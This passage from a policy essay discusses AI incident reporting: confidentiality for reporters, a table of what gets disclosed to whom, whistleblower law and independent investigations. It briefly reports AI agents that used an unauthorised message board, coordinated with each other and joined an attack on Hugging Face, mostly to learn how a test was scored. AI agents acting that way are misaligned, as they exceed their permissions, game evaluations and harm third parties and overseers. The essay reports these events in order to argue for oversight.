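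Australia may build on a weaker form of protection. The rapid review suggested protecting people who disclose AI incidents with safeguards "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Under the existing rules, when an organisation tells the government's cyber agencies about an attack, regulators generally can't use that information against it, but they can still investigate and penalise it using evidence from elsewhere. This level of protection seems about right for AI developers.

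### Protecting the reporter and releasing the warning

Confidentiality encourages people to report, but a report protects nobody if the hazard it describes is never shared. The aviation system therefore publishes the hazard and withholds the reporter's name. An alert about a confusing runway sign, for example, has to name the airport but not the person who took the wrong turn.

It is harder to do this with AI, because a warning that leaves out the product is useless and the product's name identifies the developer. A scheme can offer the nurse or engineer secrecy, while the developer can get only limits on how a regulator uses its report. For the dosing assistant, the division could be:

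| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version, what goes wrong and what to do | Every exposed hospital, or everyone if nobody can identify the hospitals | As soon as a warning would do more good than harm |
| Name of the nurse and her hospital | Only the staff who take the report | They delete it once they have no more questions |
| The developer's internal messages and staff interviews | Investigators | On request, with limits on their use as evidence |
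| The cause, and when the developer first knew | The public | By a fixed date after the fix |

The developer's earlier notice about double doses fits this division. It mentions only that one hospital reported them, which doesn't identify the nurse unless that hospital is the only one using version 4.2. In that case, the developer's staff should phone the hospital and don't need to issue a public message.

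Developers will object most to the last row. But without it, confidentiality would also hide how long they waited, and the public could not tell a company that called the hospitals within an hour from one that took a month. A security flaw may justify a later date, but the delay should not be indefinite.

### Employees who speak up

An employee is often the first person who could tell an outsider. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who built the doubled-dose update would have to rely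 on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has formally covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to report problems. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the reward is the obvious explanation. A reward for reporting AI incidents would be harder to design, because a near miss produces no recovered money to share, and a large reward could tempt someone to wait to report a small problem until it would earn more.

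Companies can also use financial pressure to keep former employees quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. The company dropped the practice after it became public.

Nothing published suggests that managers silenced anyone who noticed the agents' behaviour in May. Whistleblower protection would have been more relevant to the employees who wanted to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, but SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered them, because a single user's threat falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

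### What outside investigators were allowed to see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and the most common motive was to learn how the test was scored.

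METR took no payment, and its report says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. But the agreement limited the investigation to how the agents behaved. It excluded, among other things, the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026). Nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July, so the investigators couldn't assess the May and June warnings or say whether OpenAI should have told anyone sooner. On those questions the public has only OpenAI's own account, which is fairly candid about the company's mistakes.

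Anthropic agreed to more. Its September post says that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic's terms are better for finding out who knew what and when, but inviting METR was still voluntary.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. If investigations were routine, a company would have less reason to fear that agreeing to one would look like an admission of guilt. Routine investigations would also raise *q*, because a company that expects someone to read its logs can't count on an incident staying hidden.

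The National Transportation Safety Board goes further than any of these arrangements. It investigates aircraft accidents whether or not the airline consents, and it can demand documents. American law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so the people who explain a crash aren't writing a document that plaintiffs can use in court. If investigators find a danger to aircraft that are still flying, the board can issue an urgent recommendation months before it knows the full cause of the crash.
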